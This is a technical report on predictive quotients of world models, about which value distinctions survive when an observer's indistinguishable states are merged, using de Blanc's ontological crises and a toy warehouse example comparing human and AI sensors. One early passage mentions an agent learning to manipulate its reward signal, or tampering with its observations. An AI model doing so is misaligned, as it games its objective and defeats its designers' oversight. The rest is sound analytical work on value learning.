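# Predictive quotients of human and AI world models: whose sensors decide which value distinctions are kept

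## World models, values and states no observation can tell apart

A predictive quotient is a simplified world model, built by merging all the states that a given observer could never tell apart, whatever actions the observer took. The construction comes from the mathematics of automata and of planning under uncertainty. It also bears on a problem in the theory of artificial agents: how to carry values from one description of the world to another when the two contain different things.

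A world model consists of a set of possible states and rules for how they change and what observations they produce. A state is one complete way the modelled part of the world could be. An observation is what reaches the observer's senses or instruments, and it usually reveals only part of the state. For instance, in a model of a robot in a corridor with four locations, the state is the robot's location, but its camera may show only whether it has reached an end. A utility function assigns each state a number, with higher numbers for better states. An agent with a world model and a utility function can compare its actions by the states they are likely to lead to.

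### Utility functions that outlive their models

A utility function of this kind depends on the agent's model. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the function no longer applies, because the states it scored are gone. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to state in the agent's model. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious how to score any state.

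The same problem arises outside physics. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes ontological crises as cases where the things we value turn out to be missing from the better model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a more everyday example, a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. An agent that learns its model from experience can use this function only if it can identify something in the model as John Smith and something else as his health, which it may fail to do.

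An easy way to avoid the translation problem is to define utility on the agent's observations alone, since changing the model leaves them unchanged. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximizing the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. *Model-based Utility Functions* offers some support for this objection by proving that, in one small environment, an agent whose utility refers to a variable outside its observations will not tamper with those observations. So there is a good reason to attach values to hidden states, even though doing so creates the translation problem.

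### What de Blanc's method matches

De Blanc worked with models that have finitely many hidden states. At each time step the agent performs an action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the new state produces a sensor reading with some probability. Each action has its own table (a matrix) of transition probabilities, and one further table gives the probability of each reading in each state. De Blanc assumed that both models have the same possible actions and readings.

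The agent's values are defined over the states of the old model, but it now believes the new one. De Blanc proposed finding a map φ that sends each new state to an old state, or to a probability distribution over old states, and then scoring the new state by the utility of whatever φ assigns to it. He wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they are the same except for those names, φ should translate the names, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should come close to doing so.

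To turn this into something a computer can search for, de Blanc added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new. Translating a new state into the old model with φ, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹ should give a result close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the two models exchanged. A new state and its translation should also produce about the same sensor readings. He measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, which is zero when they agree. The method picks the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

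De Blanc tested his method on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five locations. A simple search from random starting points got stuck at several different answers. The best of ten runs mapped each new end to the matching old end and split the new middle location almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old interior locations. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which matches intuition. De Blanc noted that mapping from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point, but this is truer of some states than others. Each old interior location returns to itself with probability of about 0.85, while the new middle location does so with probability of only 0.276.

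De Blanc wrote that the method has "an ad-hoc character". It applies only to one class of models, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. The paper does not explain why mismatches should be added up this way, and a commenter in the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why he had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which of two distributions is treated as the true one. Another commenter thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because the choice of ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. The corridor result is sensible, but one toy case with an obvious right answer cannot show that the criterion would choose well where intuition gives no guidance.

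### Merging before matching

One weakness of the method is that it penalizes detail in the new model that makes no difference to what the agent observes. Suppose the agent's new corridor has the same four locations as the old one, plus an inert flag, on or off, that never changes and affects nothing. The new model has eight states, but it agrees with the old one about everything the agent could ever observe. Translating into the old model and back loses the flag, even if every location is matched correctly. Giving on and off equal probability on the way back then adds one bit of divergence for each of the eight states under each of the two actions, or 16 bits in all.

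Merging the indistinguishable states first removes the penalty. Merging uses an equivalence relation, a way of counting things as the same for some purpose. Everything must be equivalent to itself, the order of comparison must not matter, and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a must be equivalent to c. For example, "falls on the same weekday as" is an equivalence relation on the 365 dates of a year. It sorts them into seven classes, with each date in exactly one, and the set of those classes is the quotient.

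The purpose of a world model is prediction. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Castro, Panangaden and Precup, compares several notions of equivalence, one of which treats two states as the same if every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of observations from both. We will call this sensory equivalence. It is a demanding standard, because two states count as different if any possible experiment has different odds from each, even if nobody ever performs it. Merging each class of equivalent states into one state gives the predictive quotient. In the corridor with the flag, "third location, flag on" and "third location, flag off" merge, the eight states shrink to four, and the smaller model predicts observations exactly as the old one did.

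The predictive quotient is attractive because it removes arbitrary labels. Castro and colleagues showed that if the identity of a state counts as part of what the observer sees, two separate but otherwise identical parts of a model come out as different merely because their states carry different numbers. In a predictive quotient, a state has no identity beyond the observations it leads to. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, proved a strong version of this for observers with limited memory and a limited time horizon. His construction merges histories of observations, while the one here merges states, but the same lesson applies here. For a fixed observer, the quotient is the smallest model that preserves all the observation probabilities, it is unique apart from the names of its states, and every other model with the same probabilities maps onto it. Two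 people who write down very different models with the same observable behaviour therefore arrive at the same quotient, as one would want from a common target for translating values.

Merging duplicate states does not fully solve de Blanc's problem. His four-location and five-location corridors have no duplicates to merge. The two interior locations of the shorter corridor look alike to the agent, but a step to the right brings the right end into view from only one of them. The two corridor models differ in what they predict, so some approximate matching is still necessary. The quotient only guarantees that the matching concerns differences that could show up in an observation.

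### When a utility function survives

The guarantee has a drawback because the definition of sensory equivalence doesn't mention value. Other ways of shrinking a decision problem do take value into account. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) first groups states with the same or nearly the same immediate reward, then only splits those groups further. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a method that starts with all the states in one group, then separates them by reward and by where they lead. In their detailed definitions, Castro and colleagues also let the observer see rewards along with other observations. All of these methods keep states with different rewards apart, though the approximate version ignores differences within a chosen tolerance.

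The same method can't be used in an ontological crisis, because grouping the new model's states by value requires already knowing their values, which the translation is supposed to supply. Before any values are translated, prediction is what the two models have in common.

A utility function survives a quotient exactly when it is constant on every class, meaning that any two merged states have the same utility. Each class can then take the common value of its members. If a class contains one state worth 0 and another worth −4, no single number can be right for both. A value distinction is a difference between two states with different utilities, and the quotient erases it exactly when it puts both states in the same class. In the calendar example, merging dates into weekdays preserves a shop's opening hours if they depend only on the weekday, but it does not preserve public holidays.

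Nixon proved that his exact quotient preserves the expected value of any objective that depends only on what the agent observes and does. For rewards that depend on hidden states, he could offer only an upper limit on the error, and that limit can be too loose to be useful. This happens in Tiger, a textbook planning problem where an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and receives a reward of 10 for the right door and −100 for the wrong one. The objectives covered by the exact proof are the same sort of utility function that de Blanc rejected as proxies.

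### The warehouse

A small example will serve from here on. A food warehouse has three yes/no facts, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false:

- S: the stock looks spoiled. Anyone who looks can see it.
- T: the stock contains a toxin. It is invisible now, but people who eat the stock fall visibly ill the following week.
- D: an animal trapped in a wall is calling, at a pitch above human hearing. By stipulation it leaves no trace that a human ever meets: no smell, no damage, and no recording or report from a machine.

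Utility is −2S − 10T − 4D. Spoiled-looking stock lowers utility by 2, the toxin by 10 and the animal's distress by 4. An AI system that manages the building observes everything the staff observe and also has an ultrasonic microphone.

The three yes/no facts S, T and D make eight states. A human observer can tell states that differ in S apart at a glance. States that differ only in T look the same today, but a human can still distinguish them, because the observations differ after serving the stock and waiting a week. An observer who could not wait a week would get a different quotient, and the next section works out such cases. A human cannot distinguish states that differ only in D, because every possible sequence of human actions leads to the same observations with the same probabilities. The human's quotient therefore has four classes of two states each.

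| Looks spoiled (S) | Toxin (T) | Human's class | Utility if D = 0 | Utility if D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| yes | no | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| no | yes | 3 | −10 | −14 |
| yes | yes | 4 | −12 | −16 |

Utility is not constant on any of the four classes, so the function fails the test. The quotient keeps the distinctions that rest on S and T but erases D. Any single number assigned to a class will be wrong by at least 2 for one of its two states. This error affects decisions. Suppose opening the wall would free the animal but carry a penalty of 1. Under the original function, this is worth doing because it gains 4. An agent that scores states by the human's classes finds a penalty of 1 and no gain, because the states before and after the rescue belong to the same class.

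The AI's microphone gives different readings when D is 0 and when D is 1, so the AI can distinguish all eight states and its model keeps every distinction in the utility function. The warehouse and the values are the same in both cases, and only the sensors differ. *Epistemic Memory* (2025) defines a separate "observation quotient" for each configuration of an agent's sensors, so the classes change whenever the sensing does. De Blanc's method holds the list of sensor readings fixed, and he left the replacement of an agent's sensors as a problem for others. The same problem arises between a human and a better-equipped AI, since their lists of readings differ from the start.

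Each quotient is exact for its own observer. As Nixon put it, whether two environments are the same "depends on who is asking". But someone who wants the AI to act on human values has to choose a quotient before the translation begins, and in the warehouse that choice determines whether the animal counts at all. Should the translation keep D? Should the human's standard, the AI's or some third observer's determine which differences are real enough to carry value?

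## Working out what one observer can tell apart

Choosing between the human's quotient and the AI's first requires working out what each one contains. This was easy in the warehouse, but most world models have too many states to compare by eye. The definition of sensory equivalence also refers to every possible sequence of actions, and there are infinitely many. A short procedure solves both problems by starting with a crude grouping of the states and splitting it only where necessary.

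The procedure needs a list of the observer's possible observations, a list of the available actions and the probabilities in the world model. It has three steps:

1. Put two states in the same group if they give the same probabilities for the observer's immediate observation.
2. For each action, work out each state's probability of leading to each group. If two states in a group differ in any of these probabilities, separate them.
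3. Repeat step 2 with the new groups until a round splits nothing.

Every round except the last adds at least one group, so a model with n states needs at most n rounds.

### The warehouse, round by round

The warehouse model needs states for next week before the procedure can run on it. Suppose that after the staff serve the stock, customers are ill the next week if the stock contained the toxin and well otherwise, and that the animal's situation stays the same. This adds four states to the original eight. The staff can see whether the stock looks spoiled today and whether customers are ill next week.

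Step 1 sorts today's eight states into two groups of four, by whether the stock looks fine or spoiled. Next week's four states also form two groups, ill and well. A human who looks once and never checks back cannot split these groups any further and is left with 2 classes.

In step 2, we check where each state leads if the staff serve the stock. Of the four states where the stock looks fine, the two with the toxin lead to the "ill" group and the two without it lead to the "well" group, so these four states split into two classes. The four states where the stock looks spoiled split the same way. Today's states now form four classes, and the two states in each class differ only in D, the animal's distress. Serving the stock takes both to the same group, because the staff cannot tell next week's states apart by D either. The next round therefore splits nothing, and the procedure ends with the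 human's four classes.

Because the AI has a microphone, it sorts today's states by both S and D in step 1, which gives four groups. Serving the stock then splits each group by T, leaving the AI with 8 classes of one state each.

Each round looks one step further ahead. In a model like this one, where each action has only one possible outcome, an observer that looks n steps ahead gets the groups that exist after n rounds. If the toxin took thirty years to make anyone ill, a firm that looked only five years ahead would have two classes, and its quotient would erase the toxin's −10 as well as the animal's −4.

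The number of classes depends just as much on the list of actions. Staff who can only throw the stock away never find out about the toxin, so they have two classes however long they wait. If they had a device that lowered the pitch of the animal's calls, they would have all eight. Asking the AI for its microphone readings would have the same effect, which is why no machine in the example reports the animal.

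### Two partitions for the same observer

Nothing in the warehouse happens by chance, but in models with chance, the procedure can separate states that sensory equivalence merges. Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, found this while looking for a mathematical version of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. A bee and a person in the same meadow have different Umwelten because each can make distinctions that the other cannot.

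Ay and Löhr defined two candidates for an agent's Umwelt. The first starts with the distinctions that the sensors make immediately, then adds more until the world's dynamics never depend on a missing distinction. This is the refinement procedure, extended to cover infinitely many states. The second is sensory equivalence. They proved that the first keeps every distinction that the second keeps, and gave an example where it keeps more. The example has five states and an agent that only watches, seeing a 0 or a 1 at each step.

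| State | Observation | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

Starting from state 4 or 5, the agent sees fair coin tosses forever. Starting from state 1, it sees one fair toss, then a 0 or a 1 with equal probability as the world passes through state 2 or 3, then fair tosses forever. No experiment could distinguish state 1 from state 4 or 5. Sensory equivalence therefore gives three classes: {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}.

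The refinement procedure starts with the same three groups. In the next round, state 1 splits off because it leads to a state outside its group, while states 4 and 5 lead to states inside it. The result is {1}, {2}, {3} and {4, 5}, and another round changes nothing. If a utility function gives different values to states 1 and 4, the finer partition keeps that distinction and sensory equivalence erases it. So even after we fix an observer's sensors, actions and horizon, we still have to choose which partition to use as the quotient.

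Ay and Löhr preferred sensory equivalence because the finer partition relies on knowledge of the world's mechanism that the agent could not get from its sensors, even with unlimited data. The class {1, 4, 5} has no transition probabilities of its own, since its members move differently. Ay and Löhr answered this objection by proving that, under some technical conditions, there are always alternative dynamics that treat merged states alike and leave every observation unchanged. In the example, state 1 could use state 4's transitions, state 4 could use state 1's, or both could use any mixture of the two.

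This answer creates a problem for anyone who wants to translate values. De Blanc's method matches models partly by their transition probabilities, so it might match the merged model differently depending on which alternative dynamics someone chose, and no observation could give a reason to prefer one choice over another. Using the finer partition avoids this, but requires trusting a mechanism that the observer can't check. That trust is not absurd, because an agent in an ontological crisis does believe its new model, including the hidden mechanism. But if the quotient is meant to drop whatever could never show up in an observation, sensory equivalence fits that purpose better. This report will therefore continue to use "predictive quotient" to mean the result of merging states by sensory equivalence.

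Computing sensory equivalence directly takes a little more work than refinement. It means listing, for each state, the probability of every sequence of observations under every sequence of actions, then merging the states whose lists are identical. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) cites a result which implies that sequences of up to n steps are enough for a model with n states. When actions and observations are deterministic, as in the warehouse, the two methods give the same result.

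Ay and Löhr also considered two extreme agents. An agent that senses but cannot act can still have a rich Umwelt, while one without sensors has none, however much its actions change the world. Actions add distinctions only by changing what the agent senses. Ay and Löhr also point out that a model fitted to one fixed way of behaving can fail when the agent starts to behave differently. If the warehouse staff have always thrown out old stock, a model fitted to that habit doesn't need T, and it will mislead them if they start serving old stock. Sensory equivalence avoids this problem because it covers every available action, not just the usual ones.

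### Merging histories instead of states

Another way to build a quotient is to merge histories instead of states. A history is a record of everything the observer has done and seen so far. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) treat two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The resulting classes are called causal states.

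When someone tosses a biased coin repeatedly, for example, past tosses don't help to predict the next one, so all histories belong to a single causal state. A random sequence that never contains two 0s in a row can have two causal states, because the next symbol after a 0 must be 1, while after a 1 both symbols are equally likely. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up an ε-machine. Barnett and Crutchfield extended this to processes with inputs, such as an agent's actions, and called the result an ε-transducer. It merges two histories if they give the same probabilities of future observations for every future sequence of actions.

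This is similar to sensory equivalence, but it groups histories instead of states. A class of states represents something the observer could find out about the world, whereas a class of histories represents what the observer already knows. Suppose a human has just looked at some stock and it looks fine. That history is the same, and so belongs to the same class, whether or not the stock contains the toxin. The state quotient separates the two possibilities because serving the stock would reveal which is true. If one in ten batches of fine-looking stock contains the toxin, the history's class can have only the average penalty of −1, while the two classes of states have penalties of 0 and −10.

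Rosas and colleagues studied both kinds of merging because they wanted to test AI agents in simulated worlds that need less computation. Such a simulation only has to reproduce what the agent could detect. In one of their examples, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards, which has 13! (about 6 billion) possible arrangements. The robot sees only the colour of the top card, and it can move that card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. If six of the cards are black, merging the arrangements that have the same colours in the same positions leaves 1,716 classes.

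For histories, Rosas and colleagues propose keeping only the numbers of red and black cards since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. This is too few, because once the robot has moved all 13 cards to the bottom, the first card comes round again, so the order of the colours matters as well as the totals. But there are only about 16,000 colour sequences of up to 13 cards, so merging histories still greatly reduces the number of states. Both methods discard suits and numbers, so neither can represent a utility function that depends on whether the ace of spades is on top.

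### Canonical models and smaller ones

The main advantage of merging histories is that it gives a single answer. Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if its current state contains no information about future observations beyond what the history provides. They proved that merging the equivalent states of any predictive model yields the ε-transducer. The ε-transducer is therefore the smallest predictive model, and it is unique apart from the names of its states.

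Merging world states does not come with this guarantee. Rosas and colleagues, who call the refinement procedure bisimulation, point out that it can shrink two models of the same observable process to different results. In the five-state example, if the world starts in state 1, the agent sees fair coin tosses forever. A one-state model that produces a fair toss at every step makes exactly the same predictions. Yet refinement merges none of the four states that the world can reach from state 1, and sensory equivalence merges only 1 and 4. Merging histories gives one class in both models.

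The uniqueness result from Nixon in the previous section was also about histories, and this example shows that it only partly carries over to states. Two people whose models have the same observable behaviour are certain to reach the same quotient if they merge histories, but if they merge states, they are certain to reach the same classes only when each state in one model has an equivalent in the other. Merging states still suits the values in the warehouse better, even though the result depends more on which model someone started with, because those values concern a toxin and an animal rather than anyone's records of them. A quotient of histories can give such values only an average score.

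Merging equivalent states also does not always produce the smallest possible model. A state can be redundant without duplicating any other state, if its predictions are a mixture of other states' predictions. In the five-state example, an agent that starts in state 2 sees 00 or 01 in the first two steps, with probability 1/2 each. From state 3 it sees 10 or 11, also with probability 1/2 each. From states 1, 4 and 5, all four sequences have probability 1/4, which is the average of the other two cases. We can therefore delete states 1, 4 and 5 without changing the predictions. In the smaller model, states 2 and 3 each lead to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and an even chance of being in either one replaces each deleted state.

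A smaller model like this constrains a utility function more. In the quotient with three classes, the states in {1, 4, 5} can have any shared value. In the model with two states, that value has to be the average of the values of states 2 and 3. If states 2 and 3 are both worth 0 and the others are worth 5, only the quotient preserves the difference.

Sometimes the mixture needs negative weights. Rosas and colleagues show that a model can always be reduced to the minimum number of states if it may use "quasi-probabilities", which add up to 1 but can be negative. But nobody can run such a model by drawing its states at random, since nothing can happen with a probability of −0.1. It is also unclear what a utility function over such states would measure. The smallest model can therefore be the worst one for carrying values, even though it may be the best one for predicting observations.

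### When the state is a list of quantities

Mixtures of this kind are the basis of a simple test for models whose states are lists of numbers. Suppose the warehouse has three quantities instead of three yes/no facts: x₁ is the visible spoilage, x₂ the amount of toxin and x₃ the animal's distress. At each step they change as follows:

- new x₁ = 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂
- new x₂ = 0.8x₂
- new x₃ = 0.7x₃

The coefficients form a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.7). The human's only sensor reads x₁, so its row is (1, 0, 0).

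The first reading, y₀, is x₁ itself. The second, y₁, is 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the third is 0.81x₁ + 0.85x₂. Writing these coefficients as rows gives the observability matrix, which shows how each reading depends on the starting state:

| Reading | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0 |

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows you can choose so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, because the third row equals 1.7 times the second minus 0.72 times the first. Every later reading is also a combination of the first two, so waiting longer adds no information. Two states belong to the same class exactly when they agree on x₁ and x₂, whatever their values of x₃.

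A linear utility function, which multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results, therefore survives only if its weight on x₃ is zero. For example, the function −2x₁ − 10x₂ − 4x₃ has the same weights as the original warehouse. Its first two terms equal 16y₀ − 20y₁, so the human can calculate them from two readings even though the toxin is invisible. No combination of the human's readings gives the third term. The AI's microphone adds a sensor row of (0, 0, 1), which raises the rank to 3, so the whole function survives.

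Control engineers have studied this question as functional observability. They often want to know one quantity in a large system, such as a power grid, that has too few sensors to reveal its full state. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard test, which adds the weights of the desired quantity to the observability matrix as an extra row. The sensors can recover the quantity if and only if the rank stays the same. In the warehouse, adding (−2, −10, 0) leaves the rank at 2, while adding (−2, −10, −4) raises it to 3. The paper also uses functional observability to estimate the share of people infected during an epidemic in areas with little testing, from data in areas with enough testing.

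Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, proved that a quantity passes the rank test exactly when its initial value can be worked out from a finite record of inputs and readings. They also examined a test based on the eigenvalues of the dynamics (the rates at which its basic patterns grow or shrink). In one of their examples, a quantity passes this eigenvalue test even though it cannot be recovered from the sensor readings. The eigenvalue test is reliable when the matrix is diagonalizable, meaning roughly that these patterns evolve separately, so the rank test is generally safer. The warehouse matrix is diagonalizable because its eigenvalues, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, are all different. These papers treat time as continuous, but the same algebra works for a model that moves in steps.

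Nonlinear systems need a broader definition. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) defines a quantity as functionally observable if two different values of it can never produce the same measurements. When the quantity is utility, this is the condition for a utility function to survive. The engineering literature therefore provides tests for survival, but they can only check a utility function that someone has already written in terms of the model's states, so they don't solve the problem of translating it.

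Monitoring a quantity that passes can also take few internal variables. Fernando (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Minimum-Order Functional Observers from Darouach to Luenberger*, works out how many an estimator needs, which is never more than the rank of the observability matrix minus the number of independent sensors. In the warehouse this is 2 − 1 = 1, so an estimator with a single variable can follow −2x₁ − 10x₂ without representing the animal.

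Actions matter less in linear models than in the original warehouse. In their proof, Montanari and colleagues subtract the known effect of the inputs from the readings, and what remains depends only on the initial state. An observer who knows its own actions therefore learns the same thing about the initial state whatever it does. A linear model cannot represent a case like that warehouse, where serving the stock revealed the toxin and throwing it away did not.

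Engineers also use a weaker standard, *functional detectability*, that would allow an observer to ignore the third quantity. As *Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (2023) describes it for linear systems, a hidden part of the system may affect the desired quantity as long as the hidden part dies out over time. The animal's distress shrinks by 30% at every step, so an estimator that assumes it is zero will eventually be nearly right. This is often good enough for controlling a machine, but not for values, because the animal suffers in the meantime. If we add up the utility over all steps, ignoring x₃ leaves out 4/(1 − 0.7), or about 13.3, for each unit of initial distress.

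### When precision is finite

All the methods so far assume that the observer can detect any difference in probabilities or readings, however small. A tiny change to the model can therefore change the results a lot. Suppose the animal's distress adds very slightly to the toxin, so that the new x₂ is 0.8x₂ + 0.001x₃. The rank of the human's observability matrix rises from 2 to 3, and the exact quotient now keeps every difference in distress. But one unit of distress never changes any reading by more than about 0.004. If the sensor is accurate to within 0.01, the human is no better at detecting distress than before.

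Merging any states whose observations differ by less than a chosen tolerance is an obvious remedy, but Rosas and colleagues note that this looser merging distorts the model's predictions. A more basic problem is that the merging may not be well defined. Suppose three batches of stock make customers ill with probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and the observer's tolerance is 0.05. The observer cannot tell the second batch from the first or the third, but can tell the first from the third because they differ by 0.08.

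An equivalence relation would require the first and third batches to be equivalent too. "Cannot tell apart" fails this requirement as soon as there is a tolerance, so it does not sort the batches into classes, and without classes there is no quotient. Any rule that does sort them into classes must either group all three together, including two that the observer can distinguish, or separate two that the observer cannot.

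One such rule merges all states linked by a chain of indistinguishable neighbours. It can merge a batch that makes nobody ill with one that makes everybody ill, because 25 steps of 0.04 connect them. Another rule sorts probabilities into fixed intervals, such as 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.55 to 0.60. This separates 0.549 from 0.551, which no one with that tolerance could distinguish, and moving the boundaries slightly would change which batches count as the same. Neither the sensors nor the world model determines where the boundaries should go.

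More data makes the tolerance smaller but doesn't remove the problem, because two batches can always be too close for the data to separate. By the usual statistical standards, telling 0.50 from 0.54 takes roughly 2,400 customers per batch. Even a difference that small can matter. If the warehouse serves 1,000 people, the second batch makes 40 more of them ill than the first.

Instead of sorting states into classes, we can measure how far apart two states are by the largest difference in the probabilities of any observations they could lead to. Whether a value distinction survives then becomes a matter of degree. If utility is −10 times the share of customers who fall ill, two batches within 0.05 of each other can differ in utility by at most 0.5, which limits the harm of confusing them. There is no such limit for the animal's distress in the original warehouse. Two states that differ only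 in D are at distance zero for the human, so they fall within any tolerance, but their utilities differ by 4.

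## Comparing what a human and an AI can tell apart

The methods so far deal with one observer at a time. To compare two observers, we have to divide the same set of states once for each, so both quotients must come from the same world model. In the warehouse example, that model must include D, the animal's distress. The staff's own model might not include the animal, and then it would have no states that differ in D for the AI to tell apart.

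### When one quotient refines another

One quotient refines another if it separates every pair of states that the other separates. The AI's eight classes refine the human's four, since each AI class lies inside a single human class. The AI's quotient will refine the human's whenever the AI can make every observation and take every action that the human can, over at least as long a period. The AI can then run any experiment that separates two states for the human.

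Because the AI's classes refine the human's, a utility function that is constant on each human class is also constant on the smaller AI classes inside it. The AI can therefore give each of its classes the value of the human class that contains it. This rule doesn't work for translating from the AI's classes to the human's, because a human class may contain several AI classes with different values.

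The human's quotient can also refine the AI's. An AI that has only a camera and can only throw stock away has two classes, while staff who can serve the stock and wait a week have four. If we give this AI the ultrasonic microphone, neither quotient refines the other, because the AI then separates states by S and D, while the staff separate them by S and T.

This last case is probably the most realistic, because AI systems often have better instruments than people and fewer ways to act. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations (2025) maps the Earth's land surface from satellite images, radar and laser measurements. Humans can't sense radar, but a farmer can dig up a field for which the model has only data collected from orbit.

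When neither quotient refines the other, there are two natural ways to combine them. The common refinement is the coarsest partition that keeps every distinction either observer can make. Its classes are the nonempty overlaps between a class of one observer and a class of the other. The common coarsening is the finest partition that both quotients refine. If we link every two states that at least one observer merges, its classes are the sets of states connected by chains of links.

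| Partition | Facts it keeps | Classes | Terms of the utility function that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | S, T | 4 | −2S, −10T |
| AI with a microphone that cannot serve stock | S, D | 4 | −2S, −4D |
| Common refinement | S, T, D | 8 | −2S, −10T, −4D |
| Common coarsening | S | 2 | −2S |

A utility function survives both observers' quotients exactly when it is constant on the classes of the common coarsening. The common coarsening can merge states that both observers can tell apart. Suppose the stock always looks fine. In one state it is safe and no animal is trapped in the building, and in another it is toxic and a trapped animal is calling. The staff can tell these states apart by the toxin, and the AI can tell them apart by the animal. But the staff merge the first state with "safe, animal calling", and the AI merges "safe, animal calling" with the second state, so the common coarsening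 puts all three states in one class.

The common refinement can also miss distinctions that two observers could make together but neither could make alone. Suppose the staff have one gauge and the AI has another, and each shows 0 or 1. The gauges always agree if a pipe is sound and always disagree if it is cracked, but each gauge on its own behaves like a fair coin in both cases. Both observers therefore merge the two states, and so does their common refinement, but anyone who reads both gauges can tell immediately whether the pipe is cracked. An observer who pools all the sensors and actions can thus have a finer quotient than the common refinement.

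### Noisy sensors

Partitions also don't show how accurate a test is. A test that identifies toxic stock with 90% accuracy and one with 60% accuracy produce the same classes under sensory equivalence, because each gives different probabilities for toxic and safe stock.

The statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare such sensors in the early 1950s. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains it in terms of garbling. Sensor B is a garbling of sensor A if you could imitate B's readings by randomly altering A's, without looking at the state itself. For example, if you randomly flip 20% of the readings from a test that is 90% accurate, you get a garbling of it that is 74% accurate.

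Blackwell proved that one sensor is a garbling of another exactly when the other is at least as useful to everyone, whatever their utility function and however likely they think each state is. One direction is easy, because anyone with the better sensor can garble its readings to simulate the worse one and act on the result, so they never need to do worse. It is much harder to prove that if one sensor is at least as useful for every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it.

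Many pairs of sensors have no ranking. We can adapt an example from Rauh and colleagues to the warehouse, using two toxin tests. The cautious test flags every toxic batch but also flags 10% of safe ones. The lenient test flags no safe batches but misses 10% of toxic ones. Half of all batches are toxic, and the observer earns a payoff for each batch it classifies correctly.

| | Cautious test | Lenient test |
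|---|---|---|
| False alarms on safe stock | 10% | 0% |
| Toxic stock missed | 0% | 10% |
| Average payoff if safe stock is worth 2 and toxic stock 1 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Average payoff if safe stock is worth 1 and toxic stock 2 | 1.45 | 1.40 |

With the first set of payoffs, the cautious test earns 1.4. It raises no alarm for 45% of batches, all of them safe, which earns 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. When it does raise an alarm, the best guess is that the stock is toxic, which is right for another 50% of batches and earns 0.5. The lenient test earns slightly more with these payoffs, but less than the cautious test when they are swapped.

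Neither test is a garbling of the other, meaning that neither test's readings can be reproduced by randomly altering the other's. For example, if the cautious test stays silent, the stock must be safe, but no reading from the lenient test proves this, and altering its readings at random can't supply the proof. So if the staff had one test and the AI had the other, we couldn't say which was better at detecting toxins without first knowing how much each kind of mistake matters, which depends on the values we hoped to translate.

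Measuring the amount of information does not solve the problem. Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of how much a reading reduces uncertainty about a state, is about 0.76 bits for both tests. A sensor that provides more information than another can even be less useful. In another example from Rauh and colleagues, again recast as a warehouse, 3/8 of batches are worthless, 3/8 are good and 1/4 are toxic. Serving a good batch or throwing out a toxic one earns 1, and everything else earns 0.

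Suppose one sensor shows green for two thirds of worthless batches and two thirds of good ones, and red for all other batches. A second sensor shows green for every worthless batch and a third of good ones, and red for all others. The second sensor gives about 0.66 bits of information about the type of batch, compared with 0.31 for the first. But the best strategy earns 3/8 on average with the second sensor and 1/2 with the first, because the second sensor's extra information is about worthless batches, where the decision makes no difference.

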